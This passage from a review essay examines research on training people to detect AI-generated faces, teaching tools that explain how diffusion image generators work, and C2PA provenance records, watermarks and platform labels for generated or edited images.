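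Researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training online with new participants. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour of training and that people also answered faster. The viewers trained by Gray and colleagues, however, slowed down. Searching a face for errors takes longer than forming an overall impression.

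A British programme called DISCERN-AI combines a similar idea with direct instruction. It takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts, which University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes:

- People learn that familiar, well-proportioned faces are more likely to be generated, and memorable ones more likely to be real.
- They learn to use signs that viewers often overlook, such as a highly polished picture.
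- They learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help.

According to the University of Southampton, the project's plan was to have people guess whether faces were real or generated before learning the answer, with each round devoted to one feature. In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024) tested the programme on StyleGAN2 faces in four preregistered experiments with 661 people. Participants did worse than chance without the training and better than chance after it. In the last two experiments, a shortened version still worked 20 days later. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the results from Kamali and colleagues or Gray and colleagues, who did not retest people.

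### When the signs disappear

Teaching viewers to look for errors in generated images helps only when the images contain those errors. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. A fraudster can also generate twenty faces and choose one without visible errors such as misshapen ears.

Research on morphed faces, a different kind of fake, suggests that training helps less when flaws are harder to see. A morphed face blends photographs of two people so that both can use the same passport. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which training helped people spot morphs that had blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin, the training had no detectable effect. Chen and colleagues' lessons also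 helped little with faces that had no obvious errors. Gray and colleagues expect lessons like theirs to become less effective as generators improve.

Dawel and colleagues reply that their training may stay useful for longer because it relies on a bias built into generative AI. If a model learns common features, the faces it generates should stay close to the average even when details such as ears are rendered perfectly.

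That may hold for StyleGAN, which makes faces without a written prompt, but it is doubtful for current generators, because a user can ask for a tired man with a crooked nose and a scar on his chin. The model will probably still draw on typical noses and scars, but the face may be distinctive and memorable enough to pass as real. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says her team still needs to find out whether the training works on other generated faces.

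The value of a sign also depends on the generator. Kamali and colleagues taught analysts to treat plastic-looking textures as evidence of AI, while DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin. Both may be right for the pictures they cover, since the first lesson dealt with diffusion models and the second with StyleGAN2. But viewers rarely know which generator might have made a picture, so they don't know which advice to follow.

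AI-edited photographs are even harder to spot. When software changes only the expression on a face, the hands, shadows and background still come from the camera, so they show no signs of the edit. None of these lessons included a test on such pictures.

The trainers still argue for teaching people, partly because detection software is unreliable. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the leading open-source detection programs scored between 0.41 and 0.77 on fakes collected from the internet, where 1 is a perfect score. Such programs do worse after a picture is cropped, shrunk or compressed, and social networks routinely shrink and compress pictures. Dawel adds that a detection program can't easily explain its results. These are good reasons not to rely on software alone, but they don't show that a trained person would do better on the same pictures. In the DISCERN-AI project, computer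 models trained on the same signs as the human trainees were 94% accurate and outperformed them.

### What constant suspicion costs

The fake picture of the bridge in Lancaster caused disruption, but rejecting a genuine photograph can also do harm, as it did to Saeed Ismail.

Even after the lesson, the analysts misjudged about a third of the real photographs as generated. If 10 pictures in 100 were generated and the analysts judged them as they did in the test, they would catch about 9 of the fakes but also mistake about 30 of the 90 real photographs for fakes. More than three quarters of the pictures they called fake would therefore be real. Without the lesson, they would have caught about 8 fakes and mistaken about 32 real photographs for fakes.

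In daily life the analysts would probably be less suspicious than in a test where they expected fakes, so they would also miss more fakes.

Close inspection also takes time. The analysts spent an average of 27 seconds on each picture, and at that rate someone who sees 200 pictures a day would need an hour and a half to examine them all. It makes more sense to save the effort for when a picture matters, such as before sharing it or sending money because of it.

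Looking a picture up instead of studying it also has risks. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and others, which found that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. A search helps only if it leads to a reliable source, such as an earlier copy of the picture or the photographer's account.

Tina Seabrooke, one of the researchers behind DISCERN-AI, rejects the criticism that training only makes people more sceptical. She says the programme helped people catch a larger share of fakes and made them less likely to call real faces fake.

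### Why some lessons make people distrust photographs

An obvious explanation is that some lessons show people only fakes. After seeing a series of flawed generated images, people may start to see faults in real ones too. The table compares four lessons and gives changes in percentage points. Geissler and colleagues ran two studies, so each of their lessons has two figures.

| Lesson | Real examples | Change on generated images | Change on real images |
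|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues, illustrated errors | None | +13 and +13 | −4 and 0 |
| Geissler and colleagues, feedback only | 5 of 10 | −1 and +1 | 0 and +2 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | Only in the practice round | +20 | about −3 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 7 of 57 | about +8 | about +3 |

The share of real examples doesn't explain these results by itself. Only about one example in eight was real in Kamali and colleagues' lesson, yet their analysts became no worse at judging photographs. Geissler and colleagues' illustrated lesson had no real examples, and it lowered accuracy on real images in one study but not in the other. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

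The lesson that real examples teach may matter more than their number. Kamali and colleagues warned against relying on any single sign, and they chose photographs with faults unrelated to AI, such as compression damage and uneven focus, to teach analysts that a fault doesn't prove a picture is generated. The real faces in some of Chen and colleagues' lessons may have had a similar effect.

People's initial bias probably matters too. Geissler and colleagues' untaught participants tended to judge images as real, so they had a lot of room to become more suspicious. The analysts already tended to judge images as generated before their lesson. The same slides might therefore make a trusting audience more suspicious but have little effect on one that is already suspicious.

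To separate these explanations, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same lesson but vary how many real photographs it includes and whether those photographs are ordinary or faulty. The test would need many real photographs that look wrong, such as a heavily compressed crowd scene or a blanket with misspelled English on it, because newly trained viewers are most likely to reject these.

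## Lessons and tools that show how image generators work

Reading a paragraph about AI training helped viewers little in Geissler and colleagues' experiments. Other researchers, along with teachers and artists, have instead let people change a generator's settings, compare its pictures or train a small model of their own. Most of these studies are small and have no control group, so they provide weak evidence of how much a lesson helps. They provide better evidence of what people think a generator is doing while they use it, and of which explanations create new misconceptions.

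### Users who think they understand

Between 2024 and 2025, Liu and colleagues studied how artists and hobbyists learn to use image generators. They first watched eight people try Leonardo AI, which has controls such as "creativity strength". Most of them learned by trial and error, and the terms on the screen made learning harder. One participant, who didn't know what half the terms meant, said "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing".

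In a survey of 159 artists and hobbyists, 53% preferred to learn from independent tutorials, such as YouTube videos, 30% by experimenting, and 13% from the tool makers' own tutorials. Almost everyone who preferred tutorials had tried technical ones, on subjects such as neural networks and diffusion, and about half found them unhelpful. Judging by the percentages, 20 of the 54 people who didn't prefer tutorials gave confusing terminology as their main reason, and all 20 used digital tools in their art no more than sometimes. Plainer language would probably help these people most.

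Liu and colleagues then tested their own explanation on 17 people, 14 of whom had used an image generator before. At the start, ten agreed that they understood the inner workings of these tools. But when participants explained how the tools work, five said the software searches for online images and combines them, and another five said it retrieves results from an existing dataset. One of them had a background in computer science and had used image generators at least ten times. Because there were only 17 participants, at least three of the ten who said they understood must have held one of these mistaken beliefs.

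Oppenlaender and colleagues had heard the same two ideas in Finland in 2022, mostly from people who had never tried a generator. Practice doesn't seem to correct these ideas and may even make them more convincing, because changing the words often does produce a better picture, as it does with a search engine. Several of Liu and colleagues' participants blamed their own prompts when a picture came out wrong, without considering that the model might have failed or that the same prompt might work on the next attempt.

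### A comic that starts with the picture

Liu and colleagues tested an interactive, comic-style tutorial called Peek-Box. In an early version, users saw a living room and clicked on red dots to learn about the sofa, the rug and the coffee table. Six artists and two computer vision researchers reviewed this prototype. The artists found its explanations easy to follow, but the computer vision researchers objected that the dots made AI seem to reason about a scene one object at a time. Generators actually rely on patterns learned from millions of pictures. Liu and colleagues replaced the dots with an explanation of how a model learns a concept such as "living room" from many labelled pictures.

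The reviewers also disagreed about the drawings. The computer vision researchers wanted realistic images because comics might make the process look hypothetical, while the artists thought comics suited the story. Liu and colleagues kept the comics, citing earlier research that found comics improve engagement and comprehension. Comics work for teaching people to write prompts, but they can't show learners how convincing an AI-generated photograph can be.

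In the final version of Peek-Box, users enter a prompt such as "A dog is sitting in the living room" and see the result before they read any explanation. Liu and colleagues chose this order because artists often look at a result first and then work out what caused it. Users can also flip cards to compare the pictures that different prompts produce. When a picture lacks something the prompt asked for, Peek-Box introduces attention, the mechanism a model uses to give some words more weight than others. Liu and colleagues didn't compare starting with the output to starting with the explanation, though their choice seems sensible.

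Each participant did two short tasks with Peek-Box and two without it. Sixteen of the 17 said the guidance helped them understand how AI handles text prompts, and 15 said the same about tasks that began with a picture. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.91 with Peek-Box and 3.36 without, and average confusion was 2.33 with Peek-Box and 2.68 without. Liu and colleagues treat these ratings as background rather than as a test of Peek-Box. One man said he was "not confused" by a task about a cat, although his first few pictures contained no cat, and only later admitted it had been a little confusing.

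People mostly learned about prompts. One woman had believed that more detail in the prompt always puts more detail in the picture, but afterwards she expected the model to give some words more weight than others. A man first said that AI would "go around the web to look for pictures of dog". Afterwards he said that too much information could overload it, which is compatible with a web search. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether he or anyone else had stopped believing that AI searches for existing pictures. So although 16 people found the guidance helpful, some of them may still have believed that there was an original photograph to find.

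In their summary, Liu and colleagues write that many participants still preferred to experiment alone. They name four who resisted the tutorial, mainly because they feared it would limit their creativity, though one of the four would still recommend it to beginners. Another participant had no interest in the technology because "knowing the background doesn't mean you can get better output".

### Watching noise become a picture

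Several tools show the steps between noise and picture, which most products hide. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents a web page that shows how Stable Diffusion works without requiring any code. Users choose one of 13 prompts and move through the steps one at a time. They can change the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, and set the guidance strength to 0, 1, 7 or 20 to see how closely the picture follows the prompt. Each prompt also has a slightly different version. For example, adding "pixar character" to a prompt for a cute bunny makes the bunny look more cartoonish but keeps its pose. The pictures are made in advance, so the page responds at once, but users can't try their own prompts.

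In one study, 56 people who knew little about AI used both Diffusion Explainer and a popular blog post about Stable Diffusion, half starting with one and half with the other. Forty-four preferred Diffusion Explainer. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each explained particular ideas.

| Idea | Diffusion Explainer | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt guides the picture | 4.18 | 3.55 |
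| What the guidance setting does | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| What the random seed does | 4.25 | 2.88 |
| What changing the prompt does | 4.16 | 2.86 |

These are ratings of how well people felt they had learned, not test scores. The quiz only checked that people had used each tool, with questions such as which guidance values Diffusion Explainer offered. The blog post was also a weak comparison, because one participant found its jargon overwhelming. Still, the largest gaps in ratings are for settings that users could change while watching the effect, which suggests that people learn what a setting does better by moving a slider than by reading a definition.

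To keep the page simple, Lee and colleagues left out how Stable Diffusion was trained. As a result, someone who thinks the software has a library of photos could watch the whole animation and conclude that it finds a picture and slowly uncovers it.

In *Diffusion TV*, Park (2026) describes an art installation built around a 1987 television whose antenna controls how clear a generated animal looks and sounds. As visitors turn the antenna, they move through the stages that Stable Diffusion XL produced on its way from noise to picture. Park watched visitors at an exhibition in Seoul and found that most took to the antenna easily, though some younger ones struggled with the old set. He doesn't claim that the work gives people a precise understanding of diffusion.

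Turning a real antenna, however, recovers a picture that a broadcaster has already sent. A visitor who applied this idea to AI enhancement would expect the software to recover the true face behind the blur. One of the installation's three channels counters that expectation by showing imaginary animals of the future, which no camera could have filmed.

Diffusion Explainer's seed control could correct the same misunderstanding more directly. Changing the seed changes the static, which would not alter a finished picture hidden behind it. A user who changes the seed and gets a different bunny from the same prompt therefore has evidence that there was no hidden picture. Nobody has tested whether users draw that conclusion, but the possibility is a good reason for a tool to show several results from one prompt.

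More detail doesn't necessarily make a tool better for beginners. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an interface that shows when words such as "apple" and "red" gain or lose influence during generation. Eight people tried it and mostly rated it well, but they had backgrounds in machine learning, interface design or image generation. Someone deciding whether to believe a shop sign in a sharpened photo doesn't need to know when the word "red" took effect.

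### Learning about data by training a model

Diffusion Explainer leaves out training, which learners can try for themselves in Helbling and Chau's *Diffusion Explorer* (2025). They draw a shape with a mouse and train a real diffusion model on it in about ten seconds. The model produces dots rather than pictures. It turns a random cloud of them into an arrangement that resembles the drawn shape, such as a smiley face. Each dot stands for a whole picture, and the drawn shape stands for all the training pictures together.

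New dots can land on the smile where the user never put one, which makes the difference between copying and learning a pattern easy to see. But a beginner would probably need help to understand that each dot stands for a picture, and could easily think that the smiley face is the generated image. Helbling and Chau have announced a user study and expect users to learn more from the tool when it comes with a written explanation.

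The most detailed evidence from schools comes from Finland. *Enhancing children's understanding of algorithmic biases in and with text-to-image generative AI* (Vartiainen, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) describes three workshops of up to two hours each, held in spring 2023 with 209 pupils in grades four and seven. The pupils collected and labelled their own examples, trained classifiers to sort pictures or sounds, and built 71 small apps. One app could tell bears from cats and sound a warning when it detected a bear. If it made mistakes, the pupils who built it could change the examples and train it again.

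In the third workshop, researchers explained that captioned pictures from the web can also be used to train image generators. They showed the class pictures from Midjourney in which every government leader was an elderly white man and every teacher a young white woman. Small groups then made their own pictures and looked for bias. One group of fourth graders got pictures of only male firefighters and attributed this to the pictures people post online. Of the 53 groups that handed in a worksheet, 41 proposed a solution that involved the data.

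Before the workshops, pupils had to explain why an image generator drew only boys for a football poster. About a week after the last workshop, they answered a similar question about video gamers.

| How pupils explained the missing girls | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% | 23.7% |
| People's prejudices or habits | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| What the AI thinks, knows or likes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
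| Choices by the system's makers or users | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| The data or training | 7.1% | 43.8% |

This is a large change, and the children probably learned something from the hands-on lesson. The study had no control group, but so many pupils are unlikely to have started talking about training data within a few weeks on their own.

The final category may overstate how many pupils understood training, though. It includes the answer "It's called bias and it's unfair to girls", which repeats a word from the lesson without giving a cause. Other pupils gave a good explanation, that the web has more pictures of boys playing, but a child who thinks Midjourney searches the web would write the same thing. Some groups suggested posting more varied pictures online, which wouldn't change a finished model, although a developer might use those pictures to train the next one. To check whether pupils think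 the generator searches the web, a teacher could ask if it would still draw boys after someone deleted every picture online.

A simple account of training data can also lead students to blame the data for every odd result. When Midjourney drew only vintage American cars, one group of seventh graders recommended taking pictures of newer ones. Vartiainen and colleagues doubt that a shortage of newer cars in the training data was the cause. Guidance or prompt rewriting, for example, could also have skewed the output.

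The approach also seems to work for text. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, had 162 students in an introductory computing course train a small language model in their browsers. Afterwards, fewer students explained false or strange text by describing the model as if it were human, and more referred to the data and the model. The tool ran entirely on the students' devices, so a school wouldn't need to send their data anywhere.

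Few collections of training pictures are as open as LAION, which Salvaggio searched, so beginners can rarely browse a generator's data, though this might be an easier way to learn about it. Those who do see the pictures may still miss bias in them, since most people in Chen, Jang and Sundar's experiments overlooked the racial bias in the samples they saw. A tool for browsing training pictures would need to show beginners the counts, such as how many pictures captioned "judge" show women.

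### Changing one word at a time

Paired prompts let people look for bias without seeing the training data. Users enter two prompts that differ in one detail and compare the results. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes a prototype that helps young people do this, with examples such as "Boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". Because "bow" has two meanings, a generator might give the boy a weapon and the girl a ribbon. The young people then rate the harm from 1 to 5, say who could be hurt and suggest an improvement.

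Foka (2026), in *Playing Bias*, turned the method into a classroom game for 15 fine-arts students in Greece, who played it and two related games over six three-hour classes. Teams wrote three pairs of prompts for pictures of carpenters, changing only the gender within each pair. Every prompt also included ballet, an odd element meant to disrupt the model's usual output. The men in the pictures looked competent and well equipped, while the women had flowing hair and decorative poses. Some students who had thought such stereotypes were fading changed their minds.

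With one picture per prompt, though, chance can look like bias. Suppose a generator gives carpenters a tool in 60% of pictures, whatever their gender. In any one pair, there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that the man has a tool and the woman doesn't. A team with three pairs has a 1 − 0.76³ = 56% chance of getting at least one such pair from an unbiased generator. Foka reports that the contrast was consistent across pairs, which chance would rarely produce, but gives no count. Her students could sometimes fix the random seed, which removes one difference within a pair by giving both prompts the same starting noise, but the comparison still depends on a single pattern of noise. Making ten pictures from each prompt and counting the tools would be more convincing.

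The ballet theme adds another problem because ballet itself has strong associations with gender. The flowing hair may come from combining "woman" and "ballet" rather than from how the model depicts female carpenters. Foka plans to compare different themes. Some products rewrite prompts before they reach the model, so two prompts that differ by one word may end up differing by many more, and the user might never know.

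Students found it easier to notice a bias than to explain it. They couldn't look at the training data, so Foka sometimes had them search the web for stock photographs, for hints about what the models might have learned from. This can help, but it could also strengthen the belief that an image generator is a search engine. The search results may also now include generated pictures.

*PrompTHis* (2024) extends the comparison from two prompts to a whole session. It draws a map in which lines between images show how the prompt changed and distances show how much the picture changed. Tests with eleven amateurs and interviews with six other users suggested that the map helps people review their attempts and make sense of the model. The map could also show when a small change in wording changed the picture a lot, but users would need several results from the same prompt to know how much of that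 was chance.

Some learners can spot flaws in AI-generated pictures without a special tool because they know the subject well. In *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025), girls used AI to design fashion and found that most of the women it drew had light skin and thin bodies. When they asked for hijabs, the clothes often broke the rules of modesty, and one girl was frustrated to get a sheer top. Someone who knew less about modest dress might have accepted the picture. One girl blamed the modelling industry, where white girls dominate, "so that is all the AI knows". Another blamed the people who gather the data.

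Beginners often start with one-word prompts such as "scientist" or "woman", which are useful for this kind of lesson. Thomson and colleagues note that very short prompts often produce stereotypes, and that more specific prompts get closer to what the user wants. A class that only learns to write better prompts may stop seeing the stereotypes, although the model still has them.

### Does understanding AI lead to better pictures?

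In *Algorithmic Creativity*, Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026) gave 25 students half an hour to design a ruined medieval castle in the Brutalist style with Midjourney. A commercial design studio uses the same task in job interviews. Fourteen of the students came from a design college and 11 from a technical university. Three of the studio's artists rated the castles without knowing who had made them.

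Students with more visual literacy, meaning experience and knowledge of visual design, made castle pictures that fitted the brief better. AI literacy and prompting experience didn't predict how well a picture fitted the brief, how attractive it was, or how close it came to what the student had imagined. Visual literacy didn't predict attractiveness either, perhaps because Midjourney makes attractive pictures for almost anyone.

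The result for visual literacy is only suggestive. The researchers tested nine relationships, and if none of them were real, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would look this strong. The measure of AI literacy is a bigger problem, because students rated their own knowledge. Such ratings barely match test scores in other studies, so the finding that AI literacy made no difference may be due more to the questionnaire than to a real lack of effect.

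*The Unseen Hand* (Canossa, Toender and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the same students, found that those with more visual literacy used more adjectives and more varied prompts. They also expected more control and were often frustrated when Midjourney couldn't produce exactly what they wanted. Students with more AI literacy kept closer to the wording of the brief, accepted that some ideas would come from the software, and actively looked for its errors. Looking for errors is the habit most relevant to judging pictures, and the finding fits Thomson and colleagues' view that technical knowledge helps people assess the output, which the artists' ratings of castles couldn't test. However, the observations about frustration and errors come from a close analysis of only six students.

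### Plain words at the right moment

Replacing jargon with everyday words can create new misunderstandings. "Creativity strength" uses ordinary words, but one of Liu and colleagues' interviewees still asked what it meant, and the name suggests that the software is creative. "How far to depart from your sketch" would describe the setting better. "Enhance" is more harmful because it suggests a clearer view of something the camera recorded. "Add made-up detail" would appeal less to phone buyers, but users would be less likely to mistake a sharpened face for the person's real one.

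Some people don't want a lesson before they start, so Liu and colleagues recommend short, optional help inside the tool, especially when a result is unexpected. Two of their participants thought flawed pictures could be useful for learning. For example, if a picture is missing the cat a user asked for, the user has a reason to read about why models leave out parts of a prompt.

But this works only when the user notices that something is wrong. If a sharpened shop sign has crisp but incorrect letters, the edit looks successful, so the woman who made it has no reason to ask for help. For edits like this, the software would need to show a sentence of explanation next to every result, such as "These letters are a guess. Check them against the original."

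## Labels and provenance records on generated and edited images

An explanation inside an editing program reaches the person who makes the edit, but not the people who see the picture later. They need information that comes with the file or appears beside it. It may come from a signed record of the file's history, an invisible mark in the pixels, software that estimates whether AI was involved, or a statement from whoever posted the picture. Each supports a different conclusion, and none can establish whether a caption is true.

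### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states which device or program made it and what edits followed. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose the woman who photographed the shopping street has a phone and an editing program that both follow C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the group's technical specification. The record then works like this:

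1. The phone writes short statements about the photograph, called assertions. They can cover how the file began, which device captured it and what edits someone made.
2. The phone computes a hash, a number that depends on the contents of the file, and adds it to the statements.
3. It gathers the statements into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. The statements, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the phone stores in the file.
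4. When the woman removes the van and exports the result, the editing program adds a new manifest with its own hash and signature. The earlier manifest stays in the file.
5. A viewer's software checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the signing credential is still good. It then checks the statements, any earlier files that went into the picture, and finally whether the picture matches its hash.

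A simplified hash shows why the last check works. Suppose a picture has four pixels with the values 120, 64, 200 and 31. The hash multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results to get 972, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 2. If someone changes the third pixel from 200 to 201, the sum becomes 975 and the remainder becomes 5, which no longer matches the original. A forger could easily find another picture with a remainder of 2, but real hashes are typically 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second picture that matches.

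A forger could alter the picture and compute a new hash, but could not produce a valid signature for it without the signer's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The signature on the woman's photograph comes from the vendor of the camera or software, not from her, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024). This draft extension to the standard would let her add proof of her own identity.

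The history may also lack detail. C2PA recommends writing a new manifest only at significant moments, such as when a camera creates the file or an editing program exports it, because signing takes work. One entry can therefore cover an hour of editing. People can remove a statement they don't want to share, such as a location, but the new manifest must record the removal.

### What a check can establish

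A valid C2PA record shows that a particular signer made the statements in it and that the file has not changed since it was signed. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, so the record's reliability depends on whether the signer, such as a phone maker, is honest and can protect its keys.

A valid provenance record describing a camera photograph is good evidence that light from something reached a sensor. Like any photograph, the picture may still be staged or have a false caption. A camera would also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a generated street. Every statement in that record could be true, but the record would not prove that the street exists.

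A failed check is ambiguous. The pixels no longer match the hash if someone altered the picture to deceive people, but also if a website resized it without writing a new entry.

A missing provenance record shows almost nothing about whether an image was generated or edited. Many cameras never write a record, a screenshot is a new file without the original's history, and anyone who wants to hide an edit can delete the record. Treating images without records as suspicious would mostly hurt people with older phones. Saeed Ismail, whom strangers accused of being AI-generated, might well have had no record to show them.

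### Watermarks and detection software

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to an image's pixels, so it can survive in a screenshot even though the provenance record is lost. In a simple version, the software follows a secret pattern to raise or lower each pixel's brightness by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody can see.

To look for the mark, a detector takes each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness, multiplies it by the pattern's value at that point, and averages the results to get a score. The score is near 1 in a marked picture and near 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative products roughly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 around its average, chance will typically shift the score of a million-pixel picture by about 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05. A score of 1 is twenty times that, far too large to be chance.

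Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size raises the typical error to 0.1, but the mark is still easy to detect if the detector can line up the pattern. If compression removes nine tenths of the mark, however, the full picture scores only 0.1, and about 2% of unmarked pictures would score at least that high. Google's SynthID uses trained networks instead of this simple sum, but its makers must also balance missing marked pictures against wrongly flagging unmarked ones.

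A watermark shows that a particular company's tools generated or edited a picture, but it doesn't necessarily show how much they changed. A picture of an American pilot in Kuwait contained the SynthID watermark, even though the meeting it showed seems to have been real. A picture without that watermark may still have come from another company's generator or from an open model that doesn't add one.

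Some labels rest on detection software, which looks for statistical traces of generation and needs no help from the person who made the picture. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 in 100 pictures are generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. A third of the pictures it flags will then be real photographs. Platforms therefore shouldn't present a detector's estimate as fact.

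| Basis of a label | What a positive result shows | What no result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid provenance record | Who signed the file's history, and that the file has not changed since | Almost nothing |
| Invisible watermark | A particular company's AI tool made or changed the picture | Another tool may have made it, or the mark may be damaged |
| Detection software | The picture resembles AI output the software has learned to recognise | The software may have missed it |
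| The poster's own statement | The poster admits using AI | The poster may have kept quiet |

### What viewers take the words to mean

A label may indicate how someone made a picture or whether it is misleading, and viewers respond differently to the two. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but thought "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" meant that someone intended to mislead them. Labeling the street photograph with the missing van "manipulated" therefore implies that the photographer meant to deceive viewers, whether or not she did.

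*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI content in social media, describes an experiment that compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential harm. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Harm warnings, with or without an AI label, did more to discourage sharing.

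A platform can automatically apply a label saying that AI was used, based on data in the file. Labelling a post as misleading requires someone to judge it, which is slower and easier to get wrong. For stopping a false rumour about a flood, an AI label is a poor substitute for a fact-check.

In May 2024 Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures on its social networks, relying partly on data that editing programs had written into the files. Photographers complained that the label appeared on camera photographs after minor retouching. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu if AI had only edited the picture.

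With the label "AI info", Meta no longer wrongly tells people that AI made a photograph, but the wording is too vague for viewers to know whether a generator removed a speck of dust or invented the whole street. Many people won't see the label at all because Meta moved it into a menu.

Another experiment, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, compared label designs. It found that every design made people believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but how much they trusted the label depended on how it looked.

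### True claims with generated pictures

To find out whether labels help, researchers have to test them on true claims as well as false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* criticises an earlier experiment that used only misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in those images, but a label that made people doubt everything would have had the same effect.

The researchers behind the paper first held five focus groups, where participants expected labels to be useful but worried about how they would work in practice. They then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union, who judged true and false claims accompanied by generated or human-made images. The results, which *Unspectacular Feed* also summarises, were mixed:

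- With labels, people believed false claims less when a generated image illustrated them.
- They also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with a labelled generated image.
- They became more receptive to false claims illustrated with a human-made image.

Readers who become more sceptical of a true claim after seeing an AI label aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks a flood warning is 60% likely to be true from the text alone, and 80% likely after seeing what looks like a photograph of the water. If a label then reveals that AI made the picture, the reader should go back to about 60%. Only a fall below 60% would mean that the reader had counted the picture as evidence against the warning. Researchers could distinguish the two responses by comparing how far people believe labelled posts with how far they believe the same posts without a picture.

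Some people seem to treat "AI" as a sign of falsehood. In experiments described in the same paper, Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels reduced trust in news headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. The equivalent mistake for pictures would be to read "AI-edited" as "AI-generated" and reject a photograph when most of it is still good evidence.

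Labels can also harm those who use them honestly. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A dishonest poster avoids this loss of trust by staying silent. Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news images when the publisher explained that the images protected someone's privacy than when it cited lower costs or gave a plain disclaimer. Even so, people trusted the publisher less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

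### Pictures without a label

The survey's third result, that people believed false claims more when the accompanying pictures were human-made, is the most troubling. People apparently concluded that a picture without an AI label was more trustworthy. But the label only described the picture's origin, and a genuine old photograph of a flood in another town can still illustrate a false claim.

Platforms also leave many generated images unlabelled. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication of the video's origin, and none let them inspect the record.

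The more generated pictures a platform labels, the more a missing label should reassure a viewer. Suppose 10 pictures in 100 are generated and the platform labels 30% of those. Then 7 of the 97 unlabelled pictures are generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is generated falls only from 10% to about 7%. If the platform labelled 95%, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Viewers can't work this out because platforms don't show their labelling rate next to each picture.

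Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in August 2025, attach a C2PA record to every picture from their camera app, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in January 2025, add one to pictures edited with AI tools. If only AI pictures carry records, people may well come to assume that a picture without one is genuine. Recording ordinary photographs too lets viewers check for a record instead of relying on its absence, but the benefit depends on platforms keeping the records.

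### Photographs that AI has edited

Labels matter most for edited photographs because viewers have few other ways to tell that a photograph was edited. *CannyEdit* (2025), which introduces an editing method, includes a test with 137 people, 41 of whom had training or experience with AI-generated content. They saw a real photograph next to an edited one and picked the one they thought AI had edited. With CannyEdit's edits, the general users chose correctly 49.2% of the time and the experts 42%, while guessing would give 50%. With other editing methods, people chose correctly 76% to 89% of the time.

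The developers tested their own method and included only successful edits, so the result doesn't describe everything an editing program produces. But they also screened out people who were bad at spotting AI edits, and the remaining participants knew that one picture in every pair was edited, which made their task easier than that of someone scrolling past a single picture.

A provenance record can include the kind of edit, so a platform that reads the record could show "An object was removed with AI" instead of "AI info". Viewers would then know which conclusions to doubt, if they understood that what appears in the object's place is a guess.

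People are also inconsistent about which edits leave a picture true. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), participants used AI to edit their own photographs, some ten years old, and rated the results for "realness" on a five-point scale. They broadly accepted changes to the surroundings but seemed more cautious about edits to bodies, which averaged 3.43, and to people's appearance, which averaged 3.29. One man asked the AI to take his hand out of his pocket and found the result convincing at a glance, but on closer inspection the hands felt "different from my own".

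The most common reason for an edit was to strengthen the picture's mood. One participant gave an edited photograph 4 out of 5 because it was closer to her memory of the scene than the original. By her standard, a picture can become more real as it moves further from what the camera recorded. That standard is a poor way to decide what to tell an insurer, though it is reasonable for choosing a picture to hang at home.

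These ratings measure how plausible people find edits to their own pictures, not which edits they would want a stranger to disclose. Someone may be content to add a smile to a family photograph but object strongly when a government adds tears to an arrest photograph. The need for disclosure depends on the picture's purpose as well as how many pixels changed, so no fixed percentage could mark the point where a picture stops being a photograph.

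### When an edited picture changes a memory

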